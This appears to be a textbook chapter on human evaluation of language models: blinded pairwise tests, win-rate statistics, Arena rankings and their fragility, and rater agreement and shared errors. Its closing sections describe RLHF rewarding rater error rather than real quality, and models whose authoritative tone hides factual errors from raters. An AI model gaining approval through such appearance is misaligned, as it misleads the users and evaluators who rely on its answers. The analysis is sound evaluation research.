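Each rater sees a customer's question and two responses, labeled A and B. A script hides the model names and shuffles the sides, as in the reading session. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, also randomized the sides, so that a rater who favors one position would not favor one model as a result. The script should also remove other clues, such as a name in the greeting or a reasoning trace that only one model displays.

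The instructions give raters the criteria and the order of priority that the evaluator fixed earlier. "Choose the better response" is too vague, because one rater will reward friendliness and another brevity. The evaluator could tell the shop's raters that a response with a false statement about an order or refund loses, and that otherwise they should choose the one that leaves the customer with less to do.

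Raters also need a way to mark a tie. Without one, they have to choose between two equally good responses for a trivial reason, such as which came first. Boubdir and colleagues offered "both good" and "both bad" and counted either as a tie. Recording the two separately is useful because a team whose raters often answer "both bad" has a different problem from one whose raters often answer "both good".

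Finally, the evaluator decides how many comparisons to collect and doesn't look at the tally until she has them all. Suppose the two models are equally good, and she checks the result after every 100 comparisons, up to 500, stopping as soon as one model has a statistically significant lead. With the usual 5% threshold, she will declare a false winner about 14% of the time, because a chance lead could pass the threshold at any of the five checks.

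### Choosing between responses or rating each one

She could instead have raters score each response alone, say from 1 to 7. Boubdir and colleagues report that many evaluators consider pairwise choice less subjective and more consistent, because raters only have to make a relative judgment. A rater who gives two responses a 6 on different days may still clearly prefer one when she sees them together. Raters also use scales differently, and their standards drift, as Zhang and colleagues found with a repeated research idea.

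Ratings have some advantages over pairwise comparisons. Five models make ten possible pairings but need only five sets of ratings. A pairwise result also doesn't show how good a model is in absolute terms, so a model can win 90% of its comparisons and still be useless if the other model is worse. A sensible compromise is to have raters choose between the responses first and then answer a few yes-or-no questions about each, like those in the InstructGPT evaluation.

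### The win rate and its margin

If the tuned model has W wins and T ties in n comparisons, its win rate is:

w = (W + T/2) / n

When there are no ties, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

w ± 1.96 × √( w(1 − w) / n )

Suppose the tuned model wins 58 of 100 decisive comparisons. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or 9.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 48% to 68%. Since it includes 50%, the evaluator can't rule out that the models are equally good. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the margin, so if the tuned model wins 58% of 400, the interval runs from about 53% to 63%, and the evaluator can be fairly confident that raters prefer it.

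InstructGPT was preferred to the prompted base model 71 ± 4% of the time, and the same formula gives about that margin for 500 independent comparisons. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For the 17 cases out of 17 in the study of harmful financial advice, it would give a margin of zero, so such results need an exact binomial interval.

Before the test, the evaluator should also calculate how many comparisons she needs to detect a lead that would matter to her. If the true win rate is p, the number of decisive comparisons that gives her an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power, in statistical language) is about:

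n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True win rate | Decisive comparisons needed |
| --- | --- |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

If 40% of comparisons end in ties, she needs about 1,300 to get 780 decisive ones. With only 100 decisive comparisons, she would detect a true 55% preference rate less than one time in five. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that two models are equally good. This matters most when comparing neighboring releases.

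### Ten raters on one prompt are not ten prompts

All these figures assume that the comparisons are independent. Suppose ten raters compare two responses to a question about a lost parcel, and all ten prefer the tuned model's. The evaluator has learned a lot about that question but hardly anything about the others that customers ask, because all ten raters may have been reacting to the same chance misreading by the SFT model.

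With N verdicts in total and m on each prompt, a standard approximation for the number of independent verdicts they are worth is:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the verdicts on one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on different prompts, and 1 if raters always agree. If ten raters judge each of 100 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the 1,000 verdicts give as much information as about 270 independent ones. An observed win rate of 58% then has a margin of about 6 points, instead of the 3 points calculated by treating all the verdicts as independent. Even with unlimited raters, a prompt would never give more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent verdicts.

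She can compute the margin correctly without knowing ρ by averaging the verdicts on each prompt, treating each average as one observation, and using the spread of the 100 averages.

An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 verdicts would get the narrowest confidence interval from 1,000 prompts with one verdict each. She should divide the prompts among several raters so that the result doesn't reflect only one person's taste. She should also give some prompts to more than one rater to measure how often raters disagree.

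### Choosing which prompts to label

Many comparisons are uninformative because the two responses hardly differ. Boubdir and colleagues tried to put the more informative pairs first. For each pair, they took the probabilities that each model had given to the tokens in its own response, and measured the difference between the two sequences of probabilities using KL divergence or a related measure, cross-entropy. Raters would then start with the pairs that differed most and continue until the money ran out.

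The method worked best on two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model, where the top 20% of pairs in the KL ranking had 54.6% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22.4%. In comparisons between Flan-T5 and Dolly, the KL ranking gave slightly more ties than random selection, and cross-entropy gave about 10% fewer. Boubdir and colleagues explain that models from different families produce fewer ties to begin with. A tuned model and its SFT model are closely related, so the method should suit them, though the 2023 percentages may not carry over. The calculation also compares the models' confidence, which is only indirectly related to whether their responses differ in meaning.

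Selecting prompts changes what the win rate measures. Suppose the shop has 400 questions, and the tuned model wins 60% of the comparisons on the 200 where the responses differ. On the other 200, the responses are practically identical and every comparison is a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate over all 400 is 55%, but an evaluator who labels only the first 200 will report 60%. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their ranking can over-represent some kinds of prompts, and they recommend using it to decide what to label first rather than what to leave out.

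The evaluator can keep most of the savings without the bias. She labels the 200 pairs that differ and a random 50 of the rest, and counts each of those 50 four times. If all 50 are ties, she gets 55% again with 250 comparisons instead of 400. (She still has to base the margin on the 250 verdicts she collected.)

### A small test of a trained model

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, blind-tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before and after reinforcement learning. The reward came from written specifications rather than human preferences, so this wasn't RLHF. For each prompt, one language model wrote a list of weighted criteria, and another wrote small programs to check requirements such as length. During training, a language model judged each response against the criteria and also gave it an overall score.

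The team took 50 prompts from each of three public test sets and collected one response per prompt from each version. Three people compared the 150 pairs without knowing which version wrote which response. The team randomized the sides and allowed ties. The instructions listed instruction following, completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and writing quality. Four LLM judges compared the same pairs in both orders, and if a judge's two verdicts contradicted each other, the team counted a tie, much as VibeCheck does.

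The table gives the majority verdicts from the trained version's side, with the two percentages calculated from the counts.

| Judges | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate (tie = half) | Wins among decisive pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | 76 | 61 | 13 | 71% | 85% |
| Four LLM judges | 95 | 35 | 20 | 75% | 83% |

The trained version won 95 comparisons with the LLM judges and 76 with people, mostly because the two groups differed in how often they called a tie. When they did choose a winner, people favored the trained version slightly more often than the LLM judges did. A report should therefore give the numbers of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can work out the percentage of wins among all pairs or only among pairs with a winner.

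With ties, the margin becomes 1.96 × √( [(W + T/4)/n − w²] / n ). For the human majority it is about 5 points, giving an interval from 66% to 76%, so the lead is probably not due to luck in the choice of prompts. But Weng and colleagues call the check supplementary and say they did not design it as a statistically powered study. The three annotators were unpaid non-experts recruited internally, so they may not share the tastes of the people who would use the model.

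The result also illustrates that a win rate is a poor measure of absolute quality. Training raised the DeepSeek model's score on Arena-Hard-v2.0, the source of a third of the prompts, from 2.7 to 4.1. A larger Qwen model scored 30.6 before the team had trained it.

### Putting many models on one scale

A company with several old releases, an SFT model and two candidates will want to rank them all without testing every pair equally often. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It works like InstructGPT's reward model, but gives a score θ_i to each model i instead of to each response:

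P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Under this formula, odds multiply. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the predicted odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1 (69%). The company gets this prediction even if nobody has compared A with C. The prediction can be wrong, because the formula assumes that one number describes each model's strength. If A is best at refunds and C at technical questions, the result depends on which questions the raters saw.

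Rankings usually show the scores on a scale borrowed from the Elo system for chess players, which multiplies θ by about 174 and adds a constant. On that scale, the expected win rate of model A with rating R_A over model B with rating R_B is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a 30-point lead, 10^(−30/400) is 0.841, and 1/1.841 is 0.543. The higher-rated model should therefore win about 54% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64%.

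In the original Elo system, ratings change after every game, so the order of the games affects them. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once and doesn't depend on their order.

### Arena

The best-known ranking of this kind is on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It also corrects for style, as a later section explains.

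On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes for text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. By the Elo formula, Carbon would win 51% of comparisons with Argon.

A more detailed table from a few days earlier shows how uncertain the order was. Arena gave the leader 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and the runner-up 1522 ± 5 from 20,779. It listed a rank spread of 1 to 3 for both, meaning the data were compatible with any of those places. In a version of the table that excluded ties, the leader had 3,309 votes, so about 23% of its comparisons had been ties. Excluding ties also widened the gap between first and eighth place from 25 to 31 points. A small difference in points is hard to interpret without knowing how the ranking treats ties.

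Arena gives developers far more raters than a company could hire. But its visitors choose the prompts, and few will ask about a refund from a particular shop.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to delete to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In a set of 57,477 historical votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version.

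In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, each vote pulls on a model's rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability, so losing a match that the model should win 95% of the time pulls almost twice as hard as losing to an equal. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention.

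Huang and colleagues chose the two votes whose deletion would change the leader, but deleting two at random would almost never do so. Their result shows mainly that the two models were nearly tied. Rank spreads help convey this, although the researchers found that interval-based rankings could also change after a few deletions.

Other rankings were harder to change. Changing the leader required dropping 28 of 29,845 votes on an arena for models that handle images, and 92 of 3,355 human votes on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was more stable because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. MT-Bench also includes only six models, and a wider gap between the top two could also make the ranking more stable.

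With only two models, the evaluator can do this check in her head. If the tuned model wins 232 of 400 decisive comparisons and loses 168, she would have to delete 65 of its wins, or 16% of all the votes, to reverse the result. If it wins 204 and loses 196, deleting nine wins is enough.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) alleged in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let a few companies test many unreleased variants and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also submits models to Arena, and they disclose this in the paper.

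Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Suppose each score has a 95% margin of ±20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good variants will on average score about two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. That raises the expected win rate from 50% to 53%.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise that a company could exploit. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

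The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. The paper describes its simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. A technical critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation only drew scores from a bell curve, so the assumed spread determined the result. The critique's own simulation of 50 identical submissions found negligible differences.

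LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that all providers may test several variants, within the system's limits, and that the paper contained several incorrect claims. It argued that the selection bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It also promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

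This reply holds for the part of the advantage that comes from luck. If a variant was chosen for its score on 2,000 votes and those votes stay in the average, 2,000 fresh votes would remove about half the bias, and dropping the old votes would remove all of it. However, fresh votes don't affect real differences between variants. A company that tests 27 variants can find the one Arena's visitors like most, while a company that submits only one has to guess. The blogger Simon Willison also pointed out that Arena's early replies didn't address the unpublished scores of the withdrawn variants.

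Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributed votes and data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This imbalance could matter because the data are useful for training. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. They also reported that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A Bradley–Terry ranking relies on chains of comparisons between models, and removing so many models can weaken those chains.

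Arena has since become more open about some of this. Its September 2025 leaderboard policy says anyone can audit the ranking using the published code and the portion of votes it releases, and Arena now keeps a public log of changes to its method (LMArena, 2025).

The shop's evaluator can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose she has five candidate models from one training run, all exactly as good as the current release, and tests each in 100 decisive comparisons. The highest of the five win rates will be about 56% on average. She can use these comparisons to choose a candidate, but she should then measure its win rate on new prompts.

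## When raters disagree with one another

A win rate is an average over people who often disagree. The shop's evaluator gave some of her prompts to two raters, who often disagreed about whether the tuned model's response or the SFT model's was better. Some of these disagreements may be rating mistakes, which make the better model's lead look smaller than it is. Others may reflect differences in what customers want. Those don't need correcting, but the win rate doesn't show that some customers would be worse off with the winning model.

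### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. Both choose response A in 46 pairs and both choose response B in 26, so their raw agreement is 72%.

Some of that would have happened by luck. Each rater chose A 60 times. If they had picked at random at that rate, they would both have picked A in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the pairs and B in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, which makes 52% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with this chance agreement p_e:

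κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. These two raters' kappa of 0.42 is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa also depends on how the evaluator labels the choices. Suppose the raters agree on 85% of pairs and each prefers the tuned model 90% of the time. With the labels "tuned" and "SFT", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. Her script randomized which side each response appeared on, so each rater picked the left response about half the time. With the labels "left" and "right", chance agreement is 50%, and the same verdicts give a kappa of 0.70. Kappa is lower with the "tuned" and "SFT" labels because the formula counts agreement from the raters' strong shared preference for the tuned model as chance agreement. She should report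 raw agreement beside kappa and state which labels she used.

### Figures from published evaluations

In most published evaluations of this kind, raw agreement between raters is between 60% and 80%. Ouyang and colleagues reported it separately for the contractors who had produced InstructGPT's training data and for a second group who had not. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) had researchers and students judge the Tülu models, which were fine-tuned on public instruction data. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared standard RLHF with a version that treats several tokens as one step.

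*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) used a different statistic, Gwet's AC2. It corrects for chance differently from kappa and gives partial credit when two raters choose neighboring points on a scale.

| Study | Task | Raters | Agreement | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to customers' prompts | Contractors who passed a screening test | 72.6 ± 1.5% | Not stated with the figure |
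| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to customers' prompts | Contractors who took no screening test | 77.3 ± 1.3% | Not stated with the figure |
| Bai and colleagues | Conversations with an assistant | Crowdworkers against researchers | About 63% | Not stated with the figure |
| Touvron and colleagues | Comparisons of chat models | Three per pair | 0.37 to 0.55 (AC2) | Middle of a seven-point scale |
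| Wang and colleagues | 119 general instructions | Two per pair, from 18 researchers and students | 72% | Half a point if only one rater ties |
| Chai and colleagues | 50 summaries | Annotators | 64% | Allowed, but scoring not stated |
| Chai and colleagues | 50 dialogues | Annotators | 72% | Allowed, but scoring not stated |

The figures in the table don't support ranking the studies by how good their raters were. The AC2 values aren't percentages, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages. With 50 items per task, each of Chai and colleagues' figures has a margin of error of 12 or 13 points, so the gap between 64% and 72% may be due to chance.

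Ties affect agreement scores even more. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, two raters score one point for the same verdict, half a point if exactly one of them calls a tie, and nothing otherwise. If one rater calls a tie on 20% of pairs and the other calls a tie on every pair without reading the responses, they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Without the half points, they would score 20%.

Agreement also depends on the type of question. When Wang and colleagues asked whether a single response was acceptable, agreement rose from 72% to 84%. This judgment may be easier, but chance could also explain part of the higher agreement. If the raters had accepted 80% of all responses, they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance alone, and kappa would be 0.5.

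Even with the same raters, agreement varies from task to task. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, collected four preferences per item from a group of 16 people. They were chosen from 50 candidates with a qualifying test that required at least nine correct answers on ten easy pairs. Agreement between each rater and the others ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

Raters also agree less when the models are close in quality. Touvron and colleagues found the lowest agreement when the two models had similar win rates. If raters agree 95% of the time on half the pairs in a test and only by chance, 50% of the time, on the other half, overall agreement is about 72%, however careful the raters are. An evaluator comparing two successive releases should expect lower agreement than someone comparing a tuned model with a raw base model.

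Raters who often agree with one another can still be poor judges. In the InstructGPT study, contractors who had taken no screening test agreed with one another more often than those who had passed it. Two raters who always choose the longer response will agree perfectly. The next section covers such shared errors.

### Four reasons for the same vote

Suppose a customer writes, "My kettle arrived broken, can I change it?" Response A is "Yes. Reply with a photo and we'll send a new one today." Response B apologizes, explains exchanges and refunds, and tells the customer to post the kettle back in its original box within 14 days. Most raters choose A, but four choose B for different reasons, and the data file records their votes identically. The first was in a hurry and clicked the wrong side. The second thought the rating instructions put completeness first. The third didn't know that the shop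 never asks for broken goods back, so he missed that B is wrong. The fourth knew this but still prefers a reply that sets out every option.

Carelessness is the easiest of these to measure. The evaluator can mix in a few pairs with an obvious answer, as in the *HREF* qualifying test, and see who gets them wrong. She should spread them through the whole session, because a rater who starts out careful may not stay careful.

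Unclear instructions produce disagreements that cluster on particular kinds of prompt. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from text labeling. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", one person labels "Berlin" a place and another labels it an organization, because the instructions didn't cover city names that refer to the city's government. The paper also distinguishes ambiguous inputs, which lack information needed to interpret them, from "polyphonic" ones, which are clear but open to several valid judgments. The two can look alike in the data. "Can I change it?" is ambiguous if the message doesn't mention the kettle. More context would clarify what the customer means, but not how chatty a reply should be.

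Instructions can also leave open how to weigh one criterion against another, as in the ibuprofen example. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied this in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation, and gave it an overall rating. Kitch and Shah estimated how the reviewers as a group turned the three scores into an overall rating, then measured how far each reviewer departed from that. Using a simplified model of the process, they estimated that removing these departures would change nearly 16% of the decisions on papers.

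The shop's evaluator can look for the same thing in her raters' yes-or-no answers about each response. Suppose two raters agree that A is shorter and B is more complete, but choose differently. If she had told them which quality matters more, one of them made a mistake. If she hadn't, she should decide which matters more and collect the votes again.

Unequal expertise is a bigger problem than carelessness because adding raters may not fix it. If only one of three raters knows a shop's returns policy, the other two can outvote her on whether a kettle can be returned. Responses with checkable claims need a rater who can check them, or a source that all the raters can consult. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to check claims using Google and other tools.

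The remaining cause is taste, which Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tried to study without much interference from the others in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in a pair solved the same problem, but they differed in commenting, modularity (division into separate functions), computational complexity or readability. The raters were 73 people with a background in software engineering who had passed a test of whether they could identify such differences. Three of them rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

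Two raters' scores for the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 points if both had picked whole numbers from 0 to 5 at random. The average difference was 1.49 for readability and 1.93 for commenting, so knowing one expert's score for commenting would hardly help to predict another's. Mokhova and colleagues chose not to report an agreement coefficient, arguing that a gold standard makes no sense for subjective preferences.

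The experts could disagree this much even if each had a consistent preference. If half of them always wanted as many comments as possible and the other half as few as possible, the average gap would be even larger, at 2.5 points. Some of the disagreement may also come from missing context rather than taste. Respondents to a separate survey of 25 engineers confirmed that company and project requirements influenced all four qualities, and the raters weren't given a project to consider.

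*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagree in two ordinary preference datasets, MultiPref (four judgments per pair of responses) and HelpSteer2 (at least three). The researchers sorted the reasons into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Most disagreements did not come from annotation errors. The study also found that a standard reward model doesn't distinguish a response that every rater preferred from one that won a divided vote. A language model trained against such a reward model may therefore learn one side's preferences as if every rater shared them.

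### What 72% agreement could mean

Suppose for a moment that every pair has one better response, and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For 72% agreement, p is about 0.83. Each rater is right 83% of the time.

These errors pull a win rate toward 50%. If the tuned model's response is better in a share q of pairs, the raters will choose it in a share

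observed = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If the true win rate q is 70%, the observed win rate is 0.70 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0.17, or about 63%. This random error doesn't change which model is ahead, but it makes the lead harder to detect. The formula in the section on blinded tests gives about 50 decisive comparisons to detect a true win rate of 70% with perfect raters, and about 110 with these raters.

Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, and that for every pair, 83% of people really prefer one response and 17% prefer the other. Two people drawn at random are both in the majority with probability 0.83² and both in the minority with probability 0.17², so they agree 72% of the time. If the majority favors the tuned model in 70% of the pairs, its win rate is again 63%.

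The numbers are the same under both explanations, but what she should report differs. If the disagreement is all error, the tuned model is better in 70% of pairs and the observed 63% is an underestimate. If it is all taste, 63% is how often a customer will prefer the tuned model, and raising it to 70% would disregard the minority's preferences. She can't find out which explanation is true by collecting more votes from more people, because both predict the same votes.

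### Asking the same rater again

The evaluator can learn more by having raters judge some pairs again a few weeks later, swapping the sides as she did when reading. Raters would repeat all their verdicts if the disagreement came entirely from stable taste, but would agree with themselves only 72% of the time, as often as with anyone else, if it came entirely from independent error.

Most results will fall in between. Let S be the average rate at which raters agree with themselves and a the rate at which they agree with each other. If each rater has a stable preference and occasionally slips at random, the share of pairs on which two raters' stable preferences match is:

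t = (a − (1 − S)) / (2S − 1)

Suppose raters agree with one another on 72% of pairs (a = 72%). If they repeat 90% of their own verdicts when they judge the same pairs again, they would agree on about 78% of pairs without slips (t ≈ 78%). They would still disagree on 22%, so most of the original 28% disagreement is a lasting difference between people. If they repeat only 75% of their verdicts, t is 94%, and most of the disagreement is noise.

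Raters can keep disagreeing because one of them is mistaken, not only because their tastes differ. A rater who doesn't know the returns policy or misread the instructions will make the same mistake a month later. Asking again therefore identifies random slips but doesn't separate ignorance from taste. To do that, the evaluator has to check the facts or explain the policy and see whether the vote changes.

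People also change their minds, as Zhang, Wang and Chen found with their repeated research idea, and so do experts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine specialists scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size, then scored some of them again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The changes were small, but the percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so they may rest on very few scores.

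Raters may not be able to explain why they disagree. The nine experts also described their criteria in a questionnaire, and Lin, Hirota and colleagues used the answers to adapt a language model to imitate each expert's scores. Compared with using only the expert's professional background, adding the stated criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine and better for one. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also answered the questionnaire after scoring, so their answers may have been rationalizations. The researchers adapted only one 8-billion-parameter model in this way, and a different model or method might have made better use of the criteria. An evaluator should still ask raters for their reasons, because the answers will often reveal a misread instruction, but she shouldn't assume that the stated reason produced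 the vote.

### Many people, or many votes on each response

Most evaluations collect at most three or four votes per pair, which is too few to measure how much people disagree. If customers split 60 to 40 on a pair, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time. If one response is clearly better but each rater picks it only 83% of the time, three raters will be divided 42% of the time. A divided vote among three raters is therefore weak evidence that the pair is controversial.

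In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more votes. They gathered 31,250 human judgments, 25 per item, on a small part of a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. Raters either scored a single response or chose between two. With 25 votes, a 60–40 split will almost never look unanimous. Reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings less well on responses about which individual raters disagreed. Automatic scores are therefore less reliable where an evaluator most needs to know what different people think. Even 25 votes show only the size of a split, because one vote per person can't distinguish a difference in taste from a mistake.

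The PRISM dataset (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has fewer judgments of each response but a much wider range of people. The researchers surveyed 1,500 participants from 75 countries about their backgrounds and views, and had them talk with 21 language models. Participants scored the models' responses during these conversations, of which there were 8,011. Because each score is linked to a person's survey answers, researchers can check whether a model that does well with one group does badly with another.

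However, PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. If older people rate a model lower than younger people do, they may have different tastes, or they may have asked it harder questions. To compare groups, the shop's evaluator should show them the same responses. She can also use a short questionnaire to record who each rater is, as in PRISM.

### Majority vote or a result for each group

Suppose 60% of the shop's customers prefer terse answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and RLHF has made the help-desk model terse. If one randomly chosen customer judges the responses to each prompt, the tuned model's win rate is 60%.

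If the evaluator counts only the majority verdict on each prompt, the result depends on how many verdicts she collects. When two-fifths of customers dislike the tuned model's answers, it wins about 68% of prompts with five verdicts each, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. With 101 verdicts, the result barely reflects those customers' views.

The same arithmetic is the best argument for majority voting. Suppose one response really is better and each rater recognizes it only 60% of the time. A majority of 25 such raters will pick it on 85% of prompts. If raters are right 83% of the time, a majority of three will pick it on 92%. Majority voting is therefore a good way to remove independent errors on questions such as whether a response obeyed a word limit. It summarizes taste poorly, so for overall preference she should at least average the individual votes, which records a 60% preference as 60%.

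Even that average depends on who the raters were. Suppose the tuned model wins 80% of comparisons with repeat customers, who know how the shop works, and 40% with newcomers, who want things explained. A panel with equal numbers of each gives it 60%. But if four-fifths of the people who contact the help desk are newcomers, its expected win rate there is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40, or 48%, which puts the other model ahead. If the managers have both groups' results, they can weight them by the mix of customers they expect, which they can't do with the 60% alone.

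Reporting by group is open to reasonable objections. The shop may be able to run only one model, and someone has to choose it. A group with 50 comparisons has a margin of error of about 14 points, so small groups will often seem to disagree when they don't. Looking at many groups will also turn up some differences by chance. Khurana and colleagues point out that some differences in taste don't follow any group. These are good reasons to name two or three groups before the test and collect enough comparisons for each, but they don't make the pooled number more meaningful to the newcomers.

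A win rate also doesn't measure how much each choice matters. A terse answer might save a repeat customer 20 seconds but leave a newcomer to spend ten minutes on the phone, so a model that gives terse answers could win 60% of comparisons and still make the help desk worse. The evaluator can ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer or, better, measure how often customers have to write again.

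She can call the tuned model better without qualification if it leads in every group she named beforehand, or if the raters who prefer the other model are mistaken, for example because they liked a response for a refund promise that the shop doesn't make. If repeat customers and newcomers still choose different models after she has clarified the instructions, checked the facts and asked them again, calling one model "better" would be false for one of the groups, so she should report both win rates. The shop may still decide to release the tuned model, perhaps with a line in the system prompt telling it to explain each step to anyone who hasn't ordered before. If the shop adds that line, she should run the newcomers' test again with the new prompt.

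## When raters agree and are wrong

An evaluator can see that something needs checking when raters disagree, but she gets no such warning when they all make the same error. Suppose the tuned help-desk model assures a customer that her refund will arrive within 24 hours, while the SFT model says, correctly but clumsily, that it takes five working days. If all ten raters wrongly prefer the tuned model's response, their raw agreement is still 100%.

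### Why more raters may not help

The score that rater j gives a response has three parts:

score = q + s + e_j

Here q is the response's real quality, s is the error that all the raters share, and e_j is rater j's own error. Averaging the scores of m raters divides the typical size of their individual errors by √m but doesn't change s. If each rater's own error is typically about 1 point on a seven-point scale, these errors shift the average of four raters by about 0.5 points and the average of 100 by about 0.1.

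Majority voting works well against independent errors, but it can make shared errors worse. If 70% of raters prefer the worse response because it sounds more confident, a majority vote picks that response 78% of the time with three raters and 98% of the time with 25.

More prompts help with some shared errors. If raters overrate the SFT model's response to one question and the tuned model's response to the next, the errors roughly cancel over several hundred questions. Errors that favor the same model every time don't cancel, and RLHF tends to produce a model that benefits from them because it rewards the total score rather than q alone.

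Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and a developer keeps the one that raters score highest. Real quality and the raters' shared error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 point and 0.5 points. On average, the winning response scores 1.97 points above the mean, of which 1.58 is real quality and 0.39 is shared error. Raters therefore tend to overrate the winner, even though they don't overrate the 16 responses on average.

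Now suppose the model can barely do the task, so that real quality varies by only 0.2 points. The winner scores 0.95 points above the mean, and shared error accounts for 0.82 of those points. RLHF adjusts a model's weights instead of picking from 16 responses, but it favors high scores in a similar way. When a model has less room to improve at the task, more of its gain in approval will come from appearance.

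### Confident errors

One reason raters make the same mistakes is that a response sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language, and some responses were generated without one. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

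| Instructed tone | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

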